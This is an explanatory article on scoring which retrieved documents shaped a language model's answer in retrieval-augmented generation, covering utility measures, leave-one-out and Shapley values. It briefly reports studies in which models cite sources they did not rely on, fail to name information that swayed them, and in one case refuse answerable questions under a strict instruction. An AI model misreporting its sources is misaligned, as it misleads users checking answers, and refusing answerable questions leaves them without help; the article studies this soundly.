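# Utility-based attribution for retrieval-augmented generation: scoring which retrieved documents shaped a language model's answer

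## What it means for a document to have shaped an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents for each question, and a language model writes an answer with those documents in its input. The model can therefore use information missing from its training data, such as recent web pages or a user's own files. RAG does not by itself show which of the documents, if any, an answer depended on. To find out, utility-based attribution methods remove documents from the input, run the model again, and measure how a chosen quantity, called the utility, changes. They use these changes to compute a score for each document.

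### From a question to a set of scores

Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, wrote test questions about invented places so that a model would have to rely on the documents rather than on memory. Suppose a user asks how people in Blimpton, one of these places, traditionally greet one another, and the search step returns three short documents. Document 1 describes the greeting, in which people touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you". Document 2 is about Blimpton's vehicles, which hover at least ten centimetres off the ground, and document 3 is about its water, which freezes at 50°C. The software combines the question and the three documents into one block of text, the prompt, and passes it to the model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every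 token that could come next. In this example, it answers that people touch elbows and say "Flurp be with you".

A working system differs mainly in scale. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for example, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) cut Wikipedia into 100-token passages and fetched 30 per question with BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula. They then re-ranked the 30 with a second model and put the top five into the prompt.

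In the Blimpton case, anyone can see which document mattered. With five or ten passages on the same topic, some repeating one another and some stating things the model already learned in training, reading them is not enough to tell which ones mattered. An attribution method scores each document's contribution to the answer. Nematov and colleagues write Q for the question, D = {d₁, …, dₙ} for the n retrieved documents, and R_target for the target answer, which is the answer the model gave with all n documents present. The method takes Q, D and R_target and returns n scores, φ₁ to φₙ, where φᵢ represents the contribution of dᵢ to R_target. For Blimpton, a sensible method would make φ₁ large and leave φ₂ and φ₃ near zero.

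The target answer stays fixed during scoring. The scores describe where it came from, whether or not it is true, and they hold only for the model that wrote it. The scored unit can vary. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines the same task for any piece of the prompt, from a single word to a whole document, and mostly scores sentences.

### Causing an answer and supporting it

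"Contribution" is still ambiguous. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to two things that researchers had both been calling attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement by comparing the texts. A source may contain the statement word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same statement if a different model had written it.

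Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to write a statement, so checking it means comparing what the model wrote with what it would have written without them. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, where the comparison requires a second model trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less computation because one can delete a document and run the same model again.

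A document can support an answer without having helped produce it, even when the question is simple. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany, with one retrieved document stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. Any current model can answer this from its training. If it writes "Berlin" from memory and then cites the first document, the citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the model would have given the same answer without it. A model that did take the answer from the document would produce the same text and citation, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from the output alone.

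A document can also cause a statement that it does not support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that misreads a passage and writes something false. A search for corroboration finds no source for the false statement, while a contributive method identifies the passage that the model misread. If the model had answered that Blimptonians greet one another while hovering ten centimetres off the ground, document 2 would be the likely cause, even though it does not say this. Most utility-based methods aim at contributive attribution.

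### Why the model's own citations do not settle the matter

Many products already print citations, but *Attribution in the Age of AI* (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026), a Creative Commons article, cites a study led by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models had no attribution. The article also describes how Anthropic's assistant Claude cites sources. The system splits the retrieved material into chunks, gives each chunk an ID, and cites the IDs of chunks that support the claims in the answer. These citations are corroborative because they are based on support. They show the reader where to check a claim, but not whether the model used the chunk.

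Wallat and colleagues tested citations from Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained specifically for RAG. They had the model answer questions and selected short statements for which it had cited a document, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each statement to the end of another document and ran the model again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously rated that document relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random.

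Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They added a control run without the pasted words and counted every case, whereas the earlier test counted only those in which the old statement reappeared. Their rates were lower: about 14% and 15% on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set drawn from the web. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited a passage about him. When they pasted four words of the answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

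Khan and Bhuyan count each such move as an unfaithful citation. That is a little strong, since a citation that moves when someone plants bait may have been sound beforehand. But the test does show that the model places some citations by matching words, and such citations are poor evidence of where the answer came from.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short factual questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones made the model more likely to open a citation bracket. Activations that linked a name in the question to the same name in the document had a large effect. The model's representation of the answer itself, at the moment of writing it, was not among the most influential. Apparently, the process that produces a citation can run alongside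 the one that produces the answer without depending on it. This would fit a finding in *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) that, in all but the smallest models they tested, claims answered from memory carry citations about as often as claims taken from the passages.

### Asking the model which document mattered

A more direct approach is to ask the model which document mattered most. Naphade did this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (January 2026), using Llama-3.1-70B and 200 questions from a new dataset of contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. Each question in the dataset comes with an average of about nine passages from a web search, some arguing for yes and some for no. Naphade shuffled the passages, showed the model all of them, and asked which document number "would be most impactful if removed".

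To build the answer key, Naphade deleted each document in turn, recorded the probability that the model gave to "Yes", and chose the document whose deletion changed that probability the most in either direction. The model's choice matched the key on 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents.

The 26% deserves some caution because the answer key is not very reliable for this model. Naphade also reports that supplying all the documents moved Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "Yes" by less than one percentage point on average, about a tenth of the shift in the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B. When nine documents together have so little effect, the most influential one may matter only slightly more than the second, so a wrong reply may name a document that was nearly as influential. However, this model's yes-or-no answer did change on 12% of the questions in the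 full dataset, so the documents sometimes had an effect. The test would be more informative if it left out questions on which no document mattered.

More recent models do no better on a related test. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models factual questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns.

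The eleven models were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions a model names and the share of non-influential ones it leaves out. Chance is 0.50, and the models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.54 and named only 10% of the influential suggestions, while GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.56 and named 17%. These suggestions came from a user, not from retrieved documents, and a model may well be more likely to credit a document.

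Zhou and colleagues used training to raise the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which are closer to the RAG case, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. But they made the training labels by running the model with and without the information in question, so removal was still the standard for a method that aims to do without it.

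### Removing documents and sharing out the credit

Utility-based attribution scores a retrieved document by how much less likely the same answer becomes when that document is removed. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), a paper on generative search, describes the measurement this way and argues against the easier method of measuring how much a document and an answer overlap in wording or meaning. A search engine picks documents because they resemble the question, and the answer resembles the question too, so a document can overlap heavily with an answer it did nothing to produce.

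In the Blimpton example, document 1 makes "Flurp" a likely word at the right point in the sentence. That probability collapses if document 1 is removed, because nothing else in the prompt or in the model's training would suggest the word. Removing document 2 changes very little. The utility is the number that falls in the first case and holds steady in the second, and there are several formulas for it.

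Documents often contribute jointly to an answer, which makes their individual contributions harder to score. Another invented question from Nematov and colleagues asks about the weather in the capital of Suvsambil. One document names the capital, Savrak, and another gives the weather in Savrak. The model can't answer without both, so attributing the full loss from each removal to the document removed counts that loss twice. Cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn jointly, has dealt with this problem since the 1950s, and attribution research uses its terms. The documents are players, any subset of them is a coalition, the utility is what a coalition earns, and an attribution method divides the earnings of the full set among the players. Every utility measurement requires another run of the model, which adds computing time.

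Other methods avoid the repeated runs by using the model's internal values. Attention-based methods take the weights that set how much each earlier token feeds into the next one and add them up for each document. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the answer's probability changes with tiny changes in the numbers that represent each input token. Both need access to the model's internals, so neither works on models available only as a black box. Nematov and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether attention weights reflect causal influence.

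Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared both kinds with ContextCite, their own removal-based method, on two sets of questions and one of news summaries. They deleted the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. The test favors ContextCite, which also works by removing text. Still, removal is the right test if a document shapes an answer by making it more likely, and attention's inconsistent results across the two models make it hard to rely on.

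### Who needs the scores

Contributive scores are most clearly useful to engineers who debug RAG systems. When an answer is wrong, they need to find every document that contributed to it, a requirement that Worledge and colleagues raise for debugging in general. A reader checking an answer first needs corroboration, which is a passage that supports the claim. Contributive scores can also help the reader spot possible errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the passages that led to it do not support it.

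Attribution gives publishers and authors credit, and Hardinges and Bejan add that it can also bring them traffic and money. A corroborative citation can send a reader to a publisher's page, but paying in proportion to contribution requires contributive scores. Those scores must also be reproducible, a condition that Worledge and colleagues set for any fair scheme for paying creators.

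## Choosing what to measure when documents are removed

The most common utility is the log-likelihood of the target answer, which measures the probability the model assigns to that exact text when the prompt contains only a subset S of the documents. The main alternative is to have the model write a new answer from S and grade its quality. A document that led the model to a wrong answer can score high on log-likelihood because it makes that answer's wording more probable, yet have a negative score based on grades because it makes new answers worse.

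### The likelihood of a fixed answer

To compute the log-likelihood, the software builds a prompt from the question and the documents in S, appends the target answer, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the answer's tokens. The utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. In the notation of Nematov and colleagues, with r₁, r₂ and so on for the answer's tokens:

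v(S) = log P(R_target | Q, S) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, Q, S)

At each step of this calculation, the model receives the target answer's earlier tokens instead of generating its own, even where it would have chosen different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* to keep the results for different subsets comparable. Without it, a model without document 1 might begin "I could not find", and its third token would not correspond to the third token of the original answer. Teacher forcing also saves time, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing answer at once but must generate new text one token at a time.

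Suppose the answer about Blimpton's greeting is "They touch elbows." and each word and the full stop is one token. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Probability with document 1 | Probability without it | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| They | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| touch | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| elbows | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
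| Whole answer | 0.616 | 0.041 | 2.72 |

Removing document 1 lowers the answer's log-likelihood from about −0.49 to −3.21, making the answer about 15 times less probable. The whole drop of 2.72 comes from "touch" and "elbows". *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar concentration in real answers, using a related measure. When a model answered that a mosquito has two wings, removing the sentence that mentioned a pair of wings affected "two" more than any other token.

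In the example, "elbows" keeps a probability of 0.50 without the document because teacher forcing has already supplied "touch". This can hide a document's influence on later parts of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the response "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the software scores only the second sentence, it may find no source, because the model can infer the age from the first. The document with the birth year still caused both statements, so anyone who scores a single statement should also score the earlier ones it follows from. This takes little extra computation, since each run gives the probability of every token and the same runs can be used to score every statement.

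Log-likelihood is also sensitive to wording. If another retrieved document says that Blimptonians tap elbows, the model may write "They tap elbows" when document 1 is removed. The probability of "touch" then falls, so document 1 gets credit for the verb even though the meaning hasn't changed.

### Averages, logits and divergences

*Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by the number of tokens in the answer. This doesn't change the ranking of documents within one answer, because every score is divided by the same number, but it does affect comparisons between answers of different lengths. In the example above, the average falls by 0.68. If the same four tokens were part of a 40-token answer and nothing else in it depended on document 1, the sum would still fall by 2.72, but the average would fall by only 0.07. Averaging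 therefore understates the influence of a document that supplied one crucial fact in a long answer, while summing tends to produce larger scores for longer answers.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit instead. They take the probability p of the whole response, or of the statement they want to trace, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). ContextCite fits a linear model to the measured values, and a linear model can predict any number, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The logit avoids this mismatch because it can also be any number. In the example, the logit falls by 3.64, from 0.47 with document 1 to −3.17 without it.

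When the answer's probability p is tiny, as it is for most long answers, the logit is almost equal to the log-probability. The two differ widely when p is close to 1. A drop in p from 0.999 to 0.99 changes the log-probability by 0.009 but the logit by 2.3. For short answers that the model gives high probability even without the documents, the logit can therefore turn a very small effect into a sizeable score.

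Li and colleagues look beyond the tokens in the answer. At each position, they compare the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without a given sentence of the context. If P and Q are these two distributions and M is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, adds up P's probability for each token times the logarithm of the ratio between P's and M's probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, the JSD runs from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. A sentence's score is the sum over all positions in the answer.

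The upper limit on JSD keeps one very improbable token from outweighing the rest. With all alternatives to "touch" grouped as a single token, removing document 1 gives a JSD of 0.40 bits at that position. If the probability of "touch" fell to 0.0001 instead of 0.10, the drop in log-probability would grow from 2.08 to about 9, but the JSD would rise only to 0.61 bits.

However, the JSD has no sign. A document that supports a different answer can score as high as one that supports the answer given, because removing either changes the model's predictions. This is a drawback when the retrieved documents disagree. Li and colleagues report that the JSD did better than four other ways of comparing distributions on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. They measured accuracy by whether the top-scored sentence was marked in the dataset as supporting the answer, so the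 result is better evidence that the JSD finds corroborating sentences than that it finds the sentences that caused the answer.

### Writing a new answer and grading it

The other approach lets the model write a new answer from each subset, then scores that answer. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares each new answer with the one the model gave from the full input. It converts both into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. This still measures what shaped the original answer, but it penalizes paraphrase less. It may rate two answers as too similar when they differ only in a date or a quantity.

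*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) compares log-probability with BERTScore and BARTScore, two automatic measures of how well one text matches another. It tests the resulting explanations on all three measures, a sensible precaution because an explanation tends to score best on the measure used to produce it.

Other utilities don't use the original answer and instead measure how good an answer is. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a passage's utility is the model's accuracy with that passage minus its accuracy with no passages. An answer counts as accurate if it contains a known correct answer. On a single question, the utility can only be 1, 0 or −1, which is enough to find useful passages but too coarse to rank them.

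*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) describes a finer version in which a language model grades each new answer from 0 to 1. The model is prompted to judge whether the answer fully addresses the question with confirmed information, and to favor correct answers based on evidence over correct guesses. It also receives the reference answer if the dataset provides one. A subset's utility is the grade of its answer minus the grade of an answer written without documents.

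This calculation does not use the original answer. If document 2 caused a wrong answer, removing it should raise the grade, so it gets a negative score. Its log-likelihood score would be high, because removing it makes the wrong answer less probable. But the grader must be able to detect the error. A grader given only the misleading document and no reference answer may give a high grade to an answer that repeats it.

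Graders can also be unstable. Patel and colleagues had a model answer a question about the writer Connie May Fowler, once from four relevant sources and once with an irrelevant source added. Both answers said that she was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs as evidence. Over ten runs, the grader gave the first answer a mean score of 0.3 and the second 1.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.0. The irrelevant source would therefore get credit for an improvement of 0.7 that a human reader would not see. Repeating the grading doesn't help, because each answer gets the same score every time. This is only one pair of answers, so it doesn't show how often such jumps happen, but scores that depend on small differences between grades need some protection against them.

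One defence is to grade how well each document supports each point in the original answer, as Patel and colleagues do. This avoids grading regenerated answers. They also set scores below 0.05 to zero for the methods they compare with their own, because those methods often gave irrelevant sources tiny scores that distorted the rankings.

Sampling adds further noise when the model chooses its words partly at random. Naudot and colleagues show that this can prevent scores from adding up to the total change in utility, as they should. The calculation uses the same subset several times, for instance as the set after document 1 is added and as the set before document 2 is added. If the model writes a different answer each time, the values no longer cancel. Storing one value per subset and reusing it restores the sum but does not make that value more accurate, so an unrepresentative answer still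 distorts the scores. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise but multiplies the number of answers the model must generate.

When a reference answer exists, one can measure quality without generating or grading anything. *RepoShapley* (Huo, Zeng et al., 2026) did this for code completion, in which a model fills a gap in a file using snippets from the project's other files. It measured the average log-likelihood of the code that belonged in the gap. It also tested utilities that compare generated code with the real code, by exact match or by the number of edits needed, but a model trained on the log-likelihood results produced better completions. Exact match gives no credit to a snippet that moves the model only part of the way to the right code.

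Huo and colleagues still generated code from a short list of promising subsets before the final selection, because snippets that raise the likelihood do not always improve what the model writes.

### Access, cost and noise

| Utility | What a high score means | Access needed | Work per subset | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the target answer | The document made these words more probable | Probabilities of tokens that the user supplies | One pass over the prompt and answer | Penalises harmless rewording |
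| JSD | Removal changed the model's predictions | Probabilities of all possible tokens | One pass over the prompt and answer | Does not separate support from opposition |
| Similarity of a new answer to the target answer | The new answer stays close to the original only with the document | Text only | Writing an answer and comparing embeddings | Random sampling; may miss small factual changes |
| Grade of a new answer | The document improved the answer | Text only | Writing an answer and grading it | Random sampling; unstable grades |

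The choice of measure often depends on which model outputs are available. Pan and colleagues note that many commercial services return token probabilities but some do not, and they leave text-only services as an open problem for their method. Computing the JSD requires even more access, because it uses the probability of every possible token at each position, about 152,000 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

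Computation matters most when a method needs many subsets. Patel and colleagues used six documents per question, which form 64 subsets, so grading them all takes up to 64 new answers and 64 grades. Log-likelihood requires 64 passes through the model but no text generation. Storing results helps here too, provided the software treats the same documents in a different order as the same subset. When Patel and colleagues left out that step in a test on ten questions, token use tripled.

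### Removing documents or sentences

Whole documents are the natural unit when the scores will be used to guide retrieval or pay publishers. Sentences show more precisely where a claim came from, but there are many more of them. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets, the average number of sentences per context ranged from 32 to 166. Pan and colleagues chose sentences as a compromise, because smaller units greatly increase the number of possible subsets and paragraphs can hide which part mattered.

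Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the text around it. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a passage says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The measured effect then includes the addition of a false statement as well as the loss of a true one. This kind of dependence is rare between whole documents but constant between single words, and ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of removal less well when the units were words.

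Combining sentence scores does not always produce good document scores. Patel and colleagues removed one sentence at a time, averaged the effects within each document, and compared the highest-scored documents with those that human annotators had marked as relevant. The overlap, measured as the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.26. Removing whole documents raised it to 0.52 and used 15,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Averaging probably explains part of the gap, because if only one sentence in a ten-sentence document supplies the answer, the other nine lower the document's average.

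Any removal also shortens the prompt and moves the later documents forward. Language models give some parts of a prompt more attention than others, so some of the measured change may come from the new positions. On 30 questions with two relevant sources each, the overlap between MaxShapley's choices and the human labels was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before every model call so that no source always has a good position, but this adds some random variation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention replacing the removed text with a placeholder. A placeholder of similar length would keep the other documents in place, but the model might react to the placeholder itself.

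### The value with no documents

A model without documents still gives the target answer some probability, so the baseline v(∅) is not zero. Naudot and colleagues similarly note that, for generated text, an empty input is still valid and the model's response to it can serve as the reference point. Patel and colleagues and Huo and colleagues subtract the baseline from the utility of every subset. This leaves the document scores unchanged, because each contribution is already a difference between two utilities, but it makes clear that the amount to divide among the documents is v(D) − v(∅), which is what they added to the model's own knowledge. Pan and colleagues estimate the baseline as part of a fitted linear model, though measuring it directly takes only one model call.

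That call is worth making because low scores for every document are ambiguous. Li and colleagues suggest telling the user that the model used no passage if every sentence has a JSD below 0.02 bits. This could be wrong when two documents contain the same fact, since removing either one leaves the other to supply it. If v(D) is far above v(∅), the documents mattered, and duplication is a more likely explanation for the low scores.

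Prompt instructions also affect the baseline. Patel and colleagues told their models not to fill gaps in the sources from memory, and Claude Sonnet 4 followed this so strictly that it refused some questions the sources answered. With such an instruction and no documents, a low v(∅) may show only that the model would refuse, even if it knows the answer. Anyone who wants to measure what the documents added to the model's knowledge should leave the instruction out of every run, including the one that produces the target answer.

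### Which utility suits which purpose

For tracing an answer to its sources, the summed log-likelihood of the target answer is the best default when token probabilities are available. It takes little compute, involves no random sampling, and shows which words each document affected. For tracing a single claim, scoring only that claim's tokens is better than averaging over the whole answer. The logit is useful mainly for fitting a linear model. If only text is available, the closest substitute is the similarity between the regenerated answer and the target answer, preferably with random sampling turned off.

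For deciding which documents a system should retrieve or keep, the answer's quality matters more than its origin. The log-likelihood of a reference answer works well on test questions, followed by a final check on generated answers like Huo and colleagues' check. Without reference answers, a grader may be the only option. It then makes sense to have the grader score several paraphrases of the same answer first, because score differences between documents mean little if they are smaller than those between paraphrases.

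If publishers are paid according to attribution scores, the choice of measure determines which pages earn money. Under log-likelihood, a publisher earns money whenever its page shaped the answer, even if the page was wrong. With a reliable grader, that page would earn nothing, but with the grader that Patel and colleagues tested, an irrelevant page could earn money because the model happened to phrase its answer differently after the page was removed.

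## Exact scores: leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Two standard formulas convert a utility, which assigns a number to each subset of the documents, into a score for each document. The leave-one-out score is the utility of the full set minus the utility of the set without that document. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages the change in utility from adding the document over all subsets of the other documents. Neither formula involves sampling or fitting, but the two can give very different scores to the same documents.

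### Removing one document at a time

The leave-one-out score of document j is

v(D) − v(D without j)

For n documents, this takes n + 1 utility measurements: one with all the documents present and one for each removal.

Three small games, each with two documents A and B, show how the score behaves. All are scaled so that v(∅) = 0 and v(AB) = 1, so they differ only in the values of the single documents.

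Redundant documents can each answer the question alone. Nematov and colleagues ask about the weather in Suvsambil and supply two documents that both report sunshine, so v(A) = v(B) = 1. Complementary documents each supply a different part of the answer. For a question about the professions of Elara Vayne and Jax Korden, each document describes one of them, so v(A) = v(B) = 0.5 if half an answer is worth half the utility. Synergistic documents are useful only together. If one document names Suvsambil's capital and the other gives the weather in that city, v(A) = v(B) = 0.

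Removing B leaves A, so B's score is 1 − v(A), and likewise A's score is 1 − v(B). Each document therefore scores 0 under redundancy, 0.5 under complementarity and 1 under synergy. The two scores add up to 0, 1 and 2 respectively, although the pair is worth 1 in every case. The zeros are the most dangerous result, because an engineer who deleted every document that scored zero would delete both weather reports and lose the answer.

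Adding more copies does not raise the leave-one-out scores. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with three agents, which are language models with separate roles in a shared task. All three give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one agent leaves the value at 14, so each agent's leave-one-out score is 14 − 14 = 0.

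### Averaging over every order

A document's Shapley value is the average change in utility when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the documents one at a time, starting from none. The average is needed because the change depends on which documents were added earlier. These orders are used only in the calculation and need not match the order of the documents in the prompt. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

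Two documents can be added in two orders. Under redundancy, A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 0.5. Under complementarity, it adds 0.5 in either order. Under synergy, it adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which averages 0.5. The same holds for B.

| Game | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Leave-one-out, each document | Shapley value, each document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
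| Redundancy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Complementarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The same average can also come from subsets instead of orders:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain j, and |S| is the number of documents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the documents in S come before j. There are |S|! ways to arrange the documents before j, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after j, and n! orders in all.

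A third document makes the weights visible. Suppose document 1 names Savrak as the capital of Suvsambil, and documents 2 and 3 both give the weather in Savrak. The utility is 1 if the model has document 1 and at least one of the others, and 0 if it does not. The calculation for document 1 is:

| Documents already present | Weight | Utility without document 1 | Utility with document 1 | Weighted contribution |
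|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Document 1 gets a Shapley value of 2/3. Document 2 adds something only when document 1 is present and document 3 is not, which has a weight of 1/6, so documents 2 and 3 get 1/6 each. The leave-one-out scores are 1, 0 and 0, which give the weather reports no credit even though the answer is about the weather.

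*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) writes the weight as 1 divided by the product of n and the number of subsets of that size, which is easier to interpret. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/n. With ten documents, removing a document from the full set gets a tenth of the weight in its Shapley value, and so does adding it to an empty prompt. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on removal from the full set.

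Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can differ widely, as Jiang and colleagues' medical tests show. In one case, three agents had exact Shapley values of 3, 11 and 0 but leave-one-out scores of 0, 8 and 0. Jiang and colleagues present this as a loss of credit without redundancy. But overlap looks like the simpler explanation, because the same numbers would result if the second agent alone supplied 8 points and either of the first two could supply another 6. Over 50 cases, the rank agreement between the two scores (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) was 0.575, even though the agents worked on separate parts of each problem.

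### What equal scores hide

The Shapley value avoids the zeros, but it gives 0.5 to every document in all three games. The scores alone don't show whether deleting one document would remove none, half or all of the utility. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same point about whole models. If two models behave identically and either one alone achieves the full result, each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though removing either one would not change the result.

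The structure is still there in the utilities. For two documents, the interaction is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

which is −1 under redundancy, 0 under complementarity and 1 under synergy. A document's Shapley value is what it adds alone plus half of this interaction: 1 − 0.5, 0.5 + 0, and 0 + 0.5. Nematov and colleagues write that utility values alone cannot separate duplicates from complementary documents. That is true of the final scores, but an exact Shapley calculation has already measured every subset, so checking the interactions takes no further model calls.

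A quicker check is to compare the two scores. With two documents, a leave-one-out score below the Shapley value means overlap, and one above it means synergy. With more documents, this is only a rule of thumb, because a document can overlap with a second and depend on a third, as Document 2 does in the Savrak example.

The choice of utility also affects whether documents look complementary or synergistic. Suppose an answer contains two independent facts, each supported by a different document, and the model gives each fact a probability of 0.1 without its document and 0.9 with it. The probability of the whole answer is 0.01 with neither document, 0.09 with one and 0.81 with both. In log-likelihood, each document adds about 2.2 whether or not the other is present, so the two are complementary. In plain probability, a document adds 0.08 alone and 0.72 after the other, so the same pair looks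 synergistic.

### The four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only scoring rule that satisfies four axioms for every possible utility.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for documents |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores sum to v(D) − v(∅) | The scores divide up exactly what the documents added |
| Symmetry | If i and j add the same amount to every subset that contains neither, φᵢ = φⱼ | Interchangeable documents get equal scores |
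| Null player | If i adds nothing to any subset, φᵢ = 0 | A document that never makes a difference gets nothing |
| Additivity | φᵢ(v + u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(u) | Scores for two utilities add up to the scores for their sum |

Efficiency holds because adding the documents in any order moves the utility from v(∅) to v(D) in steps, each credited to one document. Leave-one-out satisfies the other three axioms but not efficiency. Naudot and colleagues prove the failure with the synergy game, where the leave-one-out scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

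A useful document can have a Shapley value of zero if it helps in some subsets and hurts in others, so the converse of the null player axiom is false. For example, if v(A) = 0.5, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 0.5, then A adds 0.5 on its own but subtracts 0.5 when added to B, so its Shapley value is zero. Retrieved text that distracts the model from a better source could behave this way.

Naudot and colleagues leave additivity aside because they never combine games, but it matters for log-likelihood, which combines a separate game for each token. The log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and each of these is a utility of its own. A document's Shapley value for the whole answer is therefore the sum of its values for the separate tokens, so one can break the score down by sentence and the parts will add up to the total. The logit lacks this property, because the logit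 of a whole answer is not the sum of the logits of its parts.

Game theorists have also shown, without assuming additivity, that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that a player's score depend only on what that player adds to each subset. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the four axioms determine the value of a given game even if they apply only to games built from its own subgames, which are the same game with some players left out, so uniqueness does not depend on how a rule would score unrelated utilities.

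### Does a non-additive utility break the axioms?

Nematov and colleagues misread the additivity axiom when they state that the Shapley axioms are "generally not satisfied in our RAG setting" because log-likelihood is non-additive and documents interact. If they were right, exact Shapley values would lose their main justification in the cases that matter.

They define additivity as v(S₁ ∪ S₂) = v(S₁) + v(S₂) for two sets with no documents in common, which is a condition on a single utility. The axiom is about the scores for two utilities, and requires that φᵢ(v + u) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(u). *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics states it this way, as do Patel and colleagues for retrieved sources. The axiom does not restrict how documents combine. In the synergy game, v(A) + v(B) is 0 and v(AB) is 1, so the utility is not additive, yet the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy all four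 axioms.

If a utility were additive over documents, each document would add the same amount to every subset. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values would then be identical, and n + 1 measurements would be enough. The extra measurements the Shapley formula requires are only worthwhile when documents interact.

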